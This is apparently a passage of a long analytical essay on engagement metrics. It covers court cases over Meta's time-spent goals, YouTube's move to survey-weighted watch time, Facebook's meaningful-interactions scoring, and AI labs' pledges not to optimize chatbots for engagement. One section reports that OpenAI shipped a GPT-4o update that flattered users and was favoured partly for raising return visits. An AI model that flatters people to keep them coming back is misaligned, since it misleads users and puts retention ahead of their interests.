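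The growth reported in 2026 was in total time on Instagram, which can rise because more people use it, while the milestone of 46 minutes was an average per user. Li gave no figure for that average, so investors could not tell from the call whether Instagram had reached the milestone.

### What the juries decided

In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google to blame for Kaley's depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million, as Ruwitch reports in *Meta heads to court in a landmark trial about kids* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta has appealed, challenging the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

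That determination concerns the product and the harm, so a jury could reach it without deciding whether Instagram's teams had goals for time spent after 2017. Features like endless scrolling might hook children whatever the designers' targets were. The verdict may suggest that jurors found Zuckerberg unconvincing, but it is not a ruling that he misled Congress.

The New Mexico case was more directly about honesty. The jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of its apps' harm to mental health and returned a $375 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million for treatment and prevention programs, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The total of $942 million is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which Associated Press' *New Mexico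 attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at about $60 billion. But hiding harm is different from misdescribing goals, because a company could be truthful about its goals and still conceal what its apps did to children.

A third case might have produced rulings on particular statements. A group of 29 states sued Meta in 2023, and the trial opened in Oakland in August 2026. The states had collected more than 100 statements by people at Meta they considered potentially deceptive. Meta replied that they had no proof that anyone in their states was misled. As late as April, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to hear arguments on the deception claims because the two sides could not tell her which statements were at issue, according to Daily Journal's *Meta summary judgment motions halted over missing statements* (2026).

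Meta settled with the states for up to $17.1 billion in the second week of the trial, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, and did not admit wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes the terms, which limit most teenagers to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram. This limit is much easier to check than a promise about goals, because a teenager can test it with a clock. It also requires Meta to keep measuring how long teenagers spend in its apps.

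Juries can rule on statements one at a time. In September 2026, in a separate New Mexico case, a jury found that Meta had willfully lied on 26 occasions about data privacy, hate speech and other matters, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Goals for time spent were not among the subjects reported, and no court has yet made a finding about Meta's claim that it dropped them. The documents make it fairly clear that Instagram's leaders still tracked time spent in 2022, expected it to grow and treated it as a sign of success, but they don't establish whether Instagram gave its product teams a numerical target for it.

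### Court discovery as a check

These documents became public through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath. Kaley's lawyers and the state attorneys general could demand the records because they had lawsuits in progress and judges to enforce their requests. A user who hasn't sued has no such power. Senators can ask questions and could in principle issue a subpoena, but a company may volunteer little in reply to a letter, as the exchange with Coons shows.

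Discovery was slow. The Los Angeles litigation began in October 2022, and Zuckerberg did not testify before a jury until February 2026. By then, the change he described was more than eight years old and the 2015 email was over ten. The milestones became public in the last year they covered. Someone who joined Instagram at 11, soon after Meta said it had dropped its time goals, would have been an adult before seeing any of this evidence.

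It did turn up facts that Meta's public statements had left out. In December 2021 Mosseri wrote that in early tests, more than 90% of teenagers who turned on Take a Break, a reminder to close the app, had kept it on. In Oakland he acknowledged that the share of teenagers using it had been in the low single digits before Instagram made it the default, according to The Jerusalem Post. Both statements can be true, because the 90% counts only teenagers who had turned the reminder on. If 3% of teenagers turned it on and 90% of those kept it, fewer than 3 in 100 would have a reminder.

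Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Ruwitch that litigation "can substantially change what the public knows," whoever wins. But the public learns mostly what lawyers choose to show. Lanier had thousands of pages to choose from and good reason to pick the most damaging. A spreadsheet of Instagram's team goals that never mentioned minutes would make a dull exhibit, but a complete set of these spreadsheets for every year since 2018 would be far better evidence than a memorable email. Without that set, each side can cite the documents that suit it, and records that neither side uses in court usually remain confidential.

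Even opposing lawyers can't see some records, because attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Jurors in Oakland saw a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting important information about teenagers' safety before it reached Mosseri, according to MLex (2026). If lawyers edit reports before an executive sees them, the executive's files won't show everything the company knew. Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege at the hearing where she approved the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

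The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's records, systems and staff, but not to privileged material. This could eventually make some of this checking routine. However, the auditor will be checking whether Meta complies with the settlement, and the terms listed by *JURIST* do not include a ban on goals for time spent.

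## Replacing one target with another: watch time and meaningful interactions

Zuckerberg testified that when Meta stopped setting goals for time spent, it moved to other metrics. Companies that drop a target nearly always replace it, because a ranking algorithm has to sort posts by something and managers still need a way to decide whether a redesign worked. The effect on users therefore depends on the replacement. If the new metric rises and falls with the old one, the product may hardly change. YouTube and Facebook have both publicly replaced a target, and enough of their internal records have come out to compare the announcements with what followed.

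### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to surveys

Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggestions to drive views, which rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. That year, it announced that it now favored videos that increased watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, wrote in a 2021 account for YouTube that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube accepted that loss, which is decent evidence that it had stopped targeting views. In 2013 it adopted a "big, hairy, audacious goal" of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, as Dinzeo (2026) reports in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*.

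Goodrow conceded that watch time can be misleading too, since he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To address this, YouTube adopted a metric it calls "valued watchtime." YouTube asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it only if they give it four or five.

Valued watchtime is still measured in minutes. Suppose Lantern ranks videos by the valued minutes it expects from each. A documentary that people watch for 20 minutes, and that half of them rate highly, scores 10. A five-minute sketch that 90% rate highly scores 4.5. If people had watched the documentary for only eight minutes, with the same ratings, it would have scored 4 and ranked below the sketch, so Lantern still optimizes for minutes. YouTube has not published how it combines valued watchtime with its other signals, and its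 formula may work differently.

YouTube does not promise to ignore watch time. On its current help page, YouTube says its algorithm aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction, and it lists how long people watch and how they answer surveys among the signals the algorithm learns from. In 2022, YouTube wrote on an information page that longer watch time suggests a viewer found a video more valuable. *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (The Star, 2026) reports that Goodrow told the Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time." That can be true even if the system gives watch time a large weight, because a system that also optimizes for something else is not maximizing watch time alone.

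The trial exhibits suggest that some staff saw a conflict. In a 2019 strategy paper, YouTube employees wrote that driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with their efforts on digital well-being. The quotation comes from Tech Oversight Project's *YouTube* (2026), a campaign group's selection of damaging passages, and doesn't show what YouTube decided to do about the conflict. YouTube appealed the jury's verdict in July (Huamani, 2026).

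### From a few answers to a prediction for every video

Nobody rates every video they watch, so YouTube trains a model on the survey answers it has. The model predicts how each viewer, including those who have never filled in a survey, would rate each video. To check the model, YouTube withholds some answers from training and compares them with the predictions. A recommender can then include predicted ratings in a video's score, just as it includes predicted clicks.

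People who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. Suppose Lantern surveys 500 regular viewers and 500 newcomers about a video. A hundred regulars answer, and 80 of them rate it highly. Twenty newcomers answer, and 8 of them rate it highly. The raw approval rate is 88 out of 120, or 73%. *USM* (2024) describes a standard correction, in which a second model estimates each person's chance of answering and each answer is weighted by the inverse of that chance. Each regular's answer would then count for five people and each newcomer's for 25, which lowers the approval rate to 60%. The correction works only for differences the second model can predict. If newcomers who liked the video are more likely to answer than those who were bored, and nothing in their records distinguishes the two groups, the estimate will still be too high.

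Watch time can also remain an indirect target when a platform optimizes for predicted satisfaction. Answers about satisfaction are scarce and viewing records are plentiful, so a model that estimates satisfaction will probably rely on how long similar people watched. Its predictions may then correlate with watch time more strongly than actual satisfaction does.

A company can also return to its old target through its choice of survey questions. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a 2024 review, several platforms reported that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, although this depended on the wording of the question and how they defined retention. If a company keeps only the questions that predict return visits, it is defining "satisfaction" by retention.

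### Facebook's points for interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favor posts that got people talking to each other. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Adam Mosseri (2018), who then ran News Feed, explained that the system would predict which posts users might want to discuss with friends and show those higher. He told CNN that Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing" time spent and undervaluing meaningful interactions.

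Facebook also had a less public reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and internal documents show that the company wanted to reverse the decline, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). So the new target gave less priority to time spent, but it was still a measure of engagement.

Staff had little more than a month to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post in return. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes the weights they chose for the first half of 2018.

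| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| A like | 1 |
| A reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| An RSVP to an event | 15 (30 according to Hagey and Horwitz) |
| A "significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five tokens, or roughly five words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The formula did not account for tone, so a five-word insult from a stranger would earn a post 9 points, the same as nine likes at full weight.

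Facebook cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day by showing fewer viral videos, according to its results for the end of 2017 (Facebook (2018)). This was the 5% fall mentioned earlier, which implies that people still spent about 950 million hours a day on Facebook. People often associate the fall with the new ranking, which began later. Zuckerberg presented both changes as parts of one effort, and in 2021 he defended the new metric by saying Facebook had introduced it "knowing it would mean people spent less time" (ABC News (2021)).

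Records of how the ranking change affected time spent are mixed. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, time on the platform fell while the number of daily users mostly improved. According to a November 2019 research note seen by Metz, the metric increased daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds during 2018. Both could be right if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook and scrolled more in the feed. Either way, the note is evidence against reading the change as a move away from time spent.

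Facebook also adjusted the new target where it reduced use too much. In April 2018 staff found that the target was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook was mixing more video into feeds in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for interactions was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions." This wording strongly suggests that growing sessions was one of the purposes.

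### What employees found about divisive posts

Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the fall of 2018 that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones going viral. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in a different formula. But Facebook's own researchers looked into it and found in November that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, as did links from 13 other popular publishers and domains. Other internal memos described misinformation and violent content as "inordinately prevalent" among reshares.

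Political parties told Facebook they had noticed as well. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. This is the party's own account of its motives, and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm. Still, parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints, and the weights create the incentive they described. An attack that provokes 20 long comments scores higher than a policy announcement that gets 100 likes, even if all the commenters are strangers.

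Among other fixes, Facebook's data scientists proposed that it stop boosting posts that the system predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. In spring 2020, Facebook did this for civic and health content. When a team leader proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test, according to her notes, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," where MSI stood for meaningful social interactions. Facebook had introduced this metric for users' well-being, but could now reject a change meant to protect them because it lowered the metric. Frances Haugen, who leaked the documents, told Congress that the metric also affected employees' bonuses.

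Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 it announced internally that the weight would fall to zero. Staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable."

In reply to the reporting, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization to some extent and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. A spokeswoman denied that the metric was a "sea change," saying Facebook had already ranked by likes, comments and shares. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations, but he was answering a series of articles and did not discuss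 this metric.

Stone's point is fair but limited. Partisan publishers were already good at provoking anger in 2017, as Nieman Lab (2021) notes, and nobody has published an experiment that isolates the new weights' effect on politics. But the researchers claimed only that the formula rewarded anger, and the company did not rebut that in its replies.

### How much viewing time comes along with satisfaction

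A little arithmetic shows how strongly a new target can preserve an old one. Suppose Lantern stops ranking by viewing time and shows each viewer the video with the highest predicted satisfaction out of ten candidates. Let S be a video's predicted satisfaction and T its viewing time, both measured in standard deviations from their means. If the two have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

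T = ρS + √(1 − ρ²)·E,

where E is random variation unrelated to S. Choosing a high S raises T by ρ times as much, on average, and does nothing to E. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.6, the chosen videos are therefore 0.6 × 1.54 = 0.92 standard deviations above the mean in viewing time, though Lantern never looked at viewing time when choosing.

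| Correlation of satisfaction with time | Extra viewing time, best of 10 | Extra viewing time, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 2.26 |
| 1 (same as choosing by time) | 1.54 | 2.51 |

If the average candidate video holds people for 6 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2, switching the target from viewing time to satisfaction lowers the average for the chosen video from 9.1 minutes to 7.8. A random choice would give 6. Ranking a hundred candidates by satisfaction adds almost as much viewing time as ranking ten by viewing time, and real systems often consider more than a thousand.

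The correlation of 0.6 is made up, and the other assumptions are idealized. Viewing times are skewed by a few very long sessions. Candidates also resemble each other because an earlier stage has already picked them for the same viewer, so there is less to gain by choosing among them. The correlation will also change once creators learn what the new formula rewards.

Some of this overlap is harmless, because people spend time on things they value, as Zuckerberg argued in court. YouTube found that demoting sensational tabloid content raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. Viewers also gain in the Lantern example, where choosing by satisfaction instead of time raises the average satisfaction of the chosen video from 0.92 to 1.54.

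But the overlap can also preserve the pressure the company says it has removed. In a 2018 document, also in the Tech Oversight Project's selection, YouTube estimated that 32 million people aged 13 to 24 habitually watched more than two hours a day, and that about 7% of teenagers on YouTube watched past midnight on school nights. A teenager might honestly give five stars to every video she watches between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m., but a survey about single videos would not show whether she wanted to be awake. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of well-being despite its talk of satisfaction.

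Lantern could remove the overlap by ranking videos by S − 0.6T. Average viewing time would then be the same as if the videos were chosen at random, and the chosen videos would still be 1.23 standard deviations above the mean in satisfaction, which is 80% of the original gain. This would penalize some long videos that people love. Lantern would also have to keep measuring watch time and put it back into the formula, which a blanket promise never to use watch time would rule out.

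### Measuring value

All of this assumes that a survey or a points system measures something like value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as a measurement problem, like intelligence or depression. Nobody can directly observe whether a user valued a post, so they model value as a hidden variable V and estimate P(V = 1 | behaviors), the probability that the user valued the post given everything the user did.

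The estimate needs an anchor, one behavior whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. The study of Twitter notifications used the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value. For comparison, it also assumed that none of the notifications sent at random had value and that half of those chosen by an algorithm did. In the model fitted to three days of data, the probability that a notification had value rose from 0.5 to 0.65 if the user clicked it, 0.77 if they watched a video and 0.93 if they replied.

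Those figures depend heavily on the model's structure. In an earlier version, watching a video lowered the probability to 0.25. The researchers realized that people often open a notification to find out what it is before dismissing it, so the model was wrongly treating opening as a sign of dislike. Once they added that link, the results looked sensible. The repair was reasonable, but they made it because the first answers looked wrong, which makes the sensible results weaker evidence. The high figure for replies is also suspicious because, as the researchers point out, people reply to posts that make them angry, and an angry person who enjoys the fight won't press "See less often."

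The paper recommends checking any such measure against five kinds of evidence from the standard handbook on educational and psychological testing. Facebook introduced its metric before the paper was published, but the leaked documents contain information relevant to each kind.

| Kind of evidence | Question | Facebook's metric |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the recorded behaviors cover what the word means? | The weights counted comments without regard to what they said |
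| Cognitive processes | Do people act for the reasons the designer assumes? | In Myanmar, people took "haha" on a serious post as an insult |
| Internal structure | Do the parts relate to each other as expected? | An "angry" reaction at first counted for as much as a heart |
| Relations with other variables | Does the measure agree with independent ones? | In summer 2018 surveys, many users felt their feeds had got worse |
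| Consequences | What happens when the system uses it? | Publishers and parties reported pressure to be more negative |

YouTube's check against withheld answers is useful, but it tests only whether the model can predict the stars, not whether the stars measure value. To test that, YouTube could compare the stars with what the same viewers say the next morning about the whole evening. It could ask in particular about the longest sessions, where watch time is most likely to be a poor guide to value. If viewers regret evenings of five-star videos, predicting stars more accurately will only give them more such evenings.

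## AI labs that say they do not optimize for engagement

A chatbot's maker can optimize for engagement even without a feed to rank, by preferring the version that people use for longer or come back to more often. Between August 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each distanced themselves from some form of that aim, in statements that sound similar but rule out different things.

### The wording of four statements

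In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention." "Instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks," it said it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. If OpenAI doesn't measure success by time spent, it should not set staff goals for it, and perhaps should not use it in launch decisions. But OpenAI could "care more" about finished tasks and still care about time spent. It also still measures session length, since the same post introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. And it tracks whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly," because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to."

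In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements on ChatGPT's free tier and its $8-a-month Go tier. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles, the last of which includes the promise, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This is firmer than the August wording but covers less. It no longer mentions clicks and does not mention return visits. OpenAI did not explain whether "optimize" refers to training, staff goals, launch decisions or all of them. The same principle puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue, which an outsider could check only by finding a case where they conflicted.

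In February 2026, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* that its chatbot "will remain ad-free," with no sponsored links beside conversations, no answers influenced by advertisers and no product placements that users did not ask for. Anyone with an account can check for the links. Anthropic argued that even clearly separate ads would give it a reason to optimize for the time people spend with Claude and how often they return. It criticized those metrics but did not promise to stop collecting, targeting or optimizing them. It also left open the possibility of changing this policy, writing that if it needed to revisit the decision it would be "transparent about our reasons."

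Microsoft's statement came in response to a leak. On June 2, 2026, 404 Media's *Microsoft wants to make people addicted to Scout, its new AI assistant* revealed an internal plan for Scout, an AI agent that works inside Microsoft's office software. The first of the plan's three phases was "Make people addicted." According to 404 Media's *Satya Nadella 'Not Sure' Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI*, that phase included building tools that make "people depend on it daily," and the document listed the executive in charge of Scout as an author. Two days after the leak, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the idea "absolutely a non goal!" in a message to top engineers. The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan to make Microsoft's AI agent* puts the number of engineers at about 50.

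Microsoft's public statement came from its head of communications, Frank Shaw. *Should AI Be Addictive?* (Battelle, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Our goal isn't more screen time. It's more time back." His statement covers only screen time as a goal, and only for one product. Nadella's message to engineers wasn't a public promise, even if it leaked, and it covers addiction, which no dashboard measures directly. Microsoft could keep to both statements and still judge the Scout team by its number of daily users.

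| Number | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft, for Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Does not measure success by it or optimize for it | Considers it a possible mismatch with helpfulness, without a promise | More screen time is not the goal |
| Return visits | Watches them as a sign of usefulness | Considers them a possible mismatch too, without a promise | No promise, although Nadella rejected a plan that included daily dependence |
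| Clicks | Did not measure success by them in August 2025, but now sells ads by the click | No promise | No promise |
| Advertising income | Ranks it below user trust | Takes none from conversations with Claude | No promise |

### What a return visit means

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about return visits. Users may return because a chatbot is useful, but also because yesterday's answer was wrong, because the chatbot flatters them or because they are lonely. A count of daily users does not distinguish between these reasons. Anthropic also points out that the most useful conversation may be a short one that settles the matter.

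OpenAI's distinction between how much time people spend and whether they return means little in practice, as it did with Facebook's sessions. If someone uses ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day, three days a week, and a new version brings her back for a fourth day, her weekly total rises from 60 minutes to 80.

OpenAI could separate good return visits from bad ones by finding out whether people had finished what they came to do, which is the outcome it claims to care about most, but this is difficult to measure. In August 2025 the company wrote that it was still improving how it judged long-term usefulness. By then it had been counting visits for more than two years, and companies tend to use measures that are readily available.

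### The GPT-4o update and the goal of 5%

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a *New York Times* article from late 2025 based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. "This was controversial at the time," he said, because researchers did not see why it mattered. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important metric.

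That month, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o based on a favorable A/B test, then withdrew it because the model flattered people. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, including a new reward for thumbs-up ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (the habit of telling people what pleases them). OpenAI admitted that its pre-launch checks had not included a test for sycophancy.

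In that account, OpenAI did not explain which "usage patterns" its A/B tests track. According to the more specific *Times* report, engineers had made many candidate versions and gave the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety to some users for testing. Four employees said the winner, known internally as HH, was the version whose answers users preferred and that they were more likely to return to daily. OpenAI released HH despite objections from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which said it felt off and was too eager to keep the conversation going.

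Most of these employees are not publicly named, but their account is consistent with OpenAI's. Neither account shows how much the return rate counted compared with what users said they preferred. If OpenAI would have dropped HH over a lower return rate, even with the same user ratings, then it was optimizing for the return rate when it made that decision. The internal launch notes might settle this.

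OpenAI's next steps are mixed evidence. It replaced HH within days, but with GG, a March version that chief executive Sam Altman also counted among the updates that had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying." OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users complained that it was cold, so a company that cared only about keeping users would have had reason to hesitate over the change.

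In October, Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He called the situation a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

The memo doesn't contradict OpenAI's August post, which disclaimed time and clicks but openly kept return visits, or the January 2026 principle, which mentions only time. OpenAI could also have met the memo's goal by attracting new people, without making existing users more attached. However, "pay attention to" is a mild way to describe a number that would have a target and a deadline within three months, and an ordinary reader of "Our goal isn't to hold your attention" would probably be surprised by the memo.

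OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement." A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the *Times* that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and tracks whether they come back, as a sign that it is useful. This explains why OpenAI measures return visits, but not how it would notice an unhealthy rise in daily use. The company has at least looked for signs of harm. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI staff estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. If OpenAI measured success by its number of active users, all of them would count as successes.

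### How launch decisions can optimize a number that training never uses

Neither account suggests that OpenAI put return visits into the reward that trained GPT-4o, but launch decisions can have the same effect, as they could at Lantern. If a lab keeps the version people come back to and builds the next one from it, later versions can get better at bringing people back, even if the lab doesn't know why they return.

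The effect can be large even when each step is tiny. Suppose a lab tests 50 changes to its chatbot in a year, such as a warmer greeting or a question at the end of each answer. Let X be a change's effect on retention, here the percentage of users who come back the following week. The effects are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.1 percentage points. If the lab released all 50, it could expect no change overall. If it releases only those that help, the expected gain from each proposal is

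E[max(X, 0)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.04 percentage points,

and 50 proposals bring about 2 points. Roughly 25 changes go out, each adding 0.08 points on average. A chatbot that used to keep 60% of its users from one week to the next would now keep 62%.

The example assumes that the lab measures every effect perfectly and that the effects add up. Real tests are noisy. If the test has a standard error s, the expected gain is multiplied by σ/√(σ² + s²), so an error equal to σ, the typical effect size, leaves a gain of 1.4 points instead of 2. Getting the error that low takes about 500,000 people in each group when half of all users return. A small startup could not run a test that large, but for ChatGPT in 2025 the two groups together would have been one weekly user in 800. The biggest companies can therefore select for retention most efficiently, whether or not they mean to.

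The effects of separate changes may not add up. If two changes would each bring the same person back on Thursday, making both still adds only one return visit. Changes can also combine badly, as OpenAI thinks they did in the GPT-4o update, where each had looked beneficial on its own.

Retention can also rise even if nobody at the lab looks at it, just as Lantern's satisfaction ranking favored longer viewing. Suppose the lab releases whichever changes improve users' ratings, and a change's effect on ratings has a correlation of 0.3 with its effect on retention. If the two effects are jointly normal, the lab can expect 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points of extra retention from the same 50 proposals. A rising return rate is therefore poor evidence that a lab is optimizing for it.

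Selection through launch decisions is slower than training, because each decision is a single yes or no, whereas a reward signal can score a very large number of answers. But it is harder to notice. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B test results are good. That rule might well have stopped HH, because testers could sense its flattery in conversation. It would probably not stop 25 changes worth 0.08 points each, because no tester could feel the difference any one of them made. A lab could detect the cumulative drift by keeping a small group of users on last year's version and comparing it with the current one.

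OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that makes A/B testing software, in September 2025, a month after its post about time and clicks. The purchase doesn't reveal which metrics OpenAI tests for, but it probably means that A/B tests will guide more of ChatGPT's development.

### How the business model changes the incentive

Advertising ties income to use fairly directly. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, they can pay for views or valid clicks, so each extra conversation is another chance to earn money. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains that free users can turn off ads if they accept fewer free messages a day, which in effect limits the use that ads don't pay for. When the January principles came out, the blogger Manton Reece (2026) doubted that they would last, because a company making money from ads finds it "hard not to optimize for more ads."

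A company without ads can still have reasons to want people back. A subscriber who stops opening the app will eventually cancel, and OpenAI's August post expressed the hope that users would "subscribe for the long haul." But a subscriber who chats all night pays the same as one who asks two questions a day, and costs more to serve. So a subscription business gives up less money by promising not to optimize time spent than by promising not to optimize return visits. Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, show how strong the attachment can become without advertising. When one of them, Replika, which then ran on OpenAI's technology, began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts, a former OpenAI researcher told the *Times*.

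Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives some idea of its incentives. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from subscriptions and from metered usage, which customers pay for according to how much they use the models, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue and no plan to sell ads*. Like advertising, metered billing earns a company more when people use its product more, although businesses that monitor their bills are harder to hook than teenagers using a free app. Anthropic also claims in the filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with its predecessor. A company trying to maximize usage per task would not normally promote that, but cheaper tasks may also lead customers to run more of them.

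Rijo (2026) points out in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that the filing does not mention advertising. The omission does not withdraw Anthropic's promise to forgo advertising, but an investor might want to know that the company has given up a large source of revenue, and repeating the promise in the filing would have made it more awkward to abandon. The filing does include a favorable comparison of how quickly customers took up two products, Claude Cowork and Claude Code, so Anthropic clearly measures adoption and treats growth as good news. This falls far short of showing that it bases launch decisions on return visits.

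The ad-free promise also costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic has a smaller audience to show ads to and earns most of its money from businesses. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that business customers provided more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue. It also cites a forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini. Keeping the promise is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it needed the money, which it may eventually. Rijo counts at least $269 billion in commitments to buy computing power, and Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that such commitments could test the company's position. The head of Criteo, an advertising firm, expects many AI platforms to adopt ads eventually, according to Digital Journal's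 *Many AI companies will adopt advertising says ad chief* (2026), though he would benefit if they did.

Anthropic's ownership structure gives it some protection from shareholders who might demand ads. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements would help managers who wanted to keep the promise, but they don't oblige anyone to keep it, and people who only use Claude have no vote.

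### Hitzig's warning about advertising

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who worked for two years on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned the week the company began testing ads. In a *New York Times* essay that DT Next reprinted, she did not object to advertising itself, because AI is expensive and ads can pay for it. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later versions, because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules."

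Hitzig argues that people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, their marriages and their beliefs about God partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and that ads based on those confessions could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She also cites Facebook as a precedent. Facebook once promised that users would control their data and vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes the company had advertised as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig blames gradual pressure from a business that rewarded engagement.

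Facebook's meaningful interactions metric is arguably a closer precedent for a promise about time spent, since the company introduced it in the name of well-being and later held back a change meant to protect users for the sake of the metric. OpenAI's stance on ads had already changed. Altman once called advertising a "last resort," and OpenAI went from a pilot to a self-service platform for advertisers in less than three months, according to Coinlive's *OpenAI launches advertising platform*. OpenAI's rules confine early ads mainly to consumer categories such as household goods and travel, but its *Ad policies* warn that these "may expand over time." None of this breaks the promise about time spent, but it suggests how quickly the circumstances around a promise can change.

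Hitzig also thought the erosion might have begun, citing reports that OpenAI already optimized for daily active users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering." The evidence for that is thinner, because the *Times* reported that OpenAI chose a flattering version over its testers' objections but quoted nobody who described setting out to make the model flatter people. The timing also fits her argument poorly, since OpenAI set its goal for daily users in October 2025 and the ads did not start until February 2026. Perhaps the company was building an audience to sell to advertisers, but Turley blamed competition in the message, and competition would also push a lab without ads to seek more daily users.

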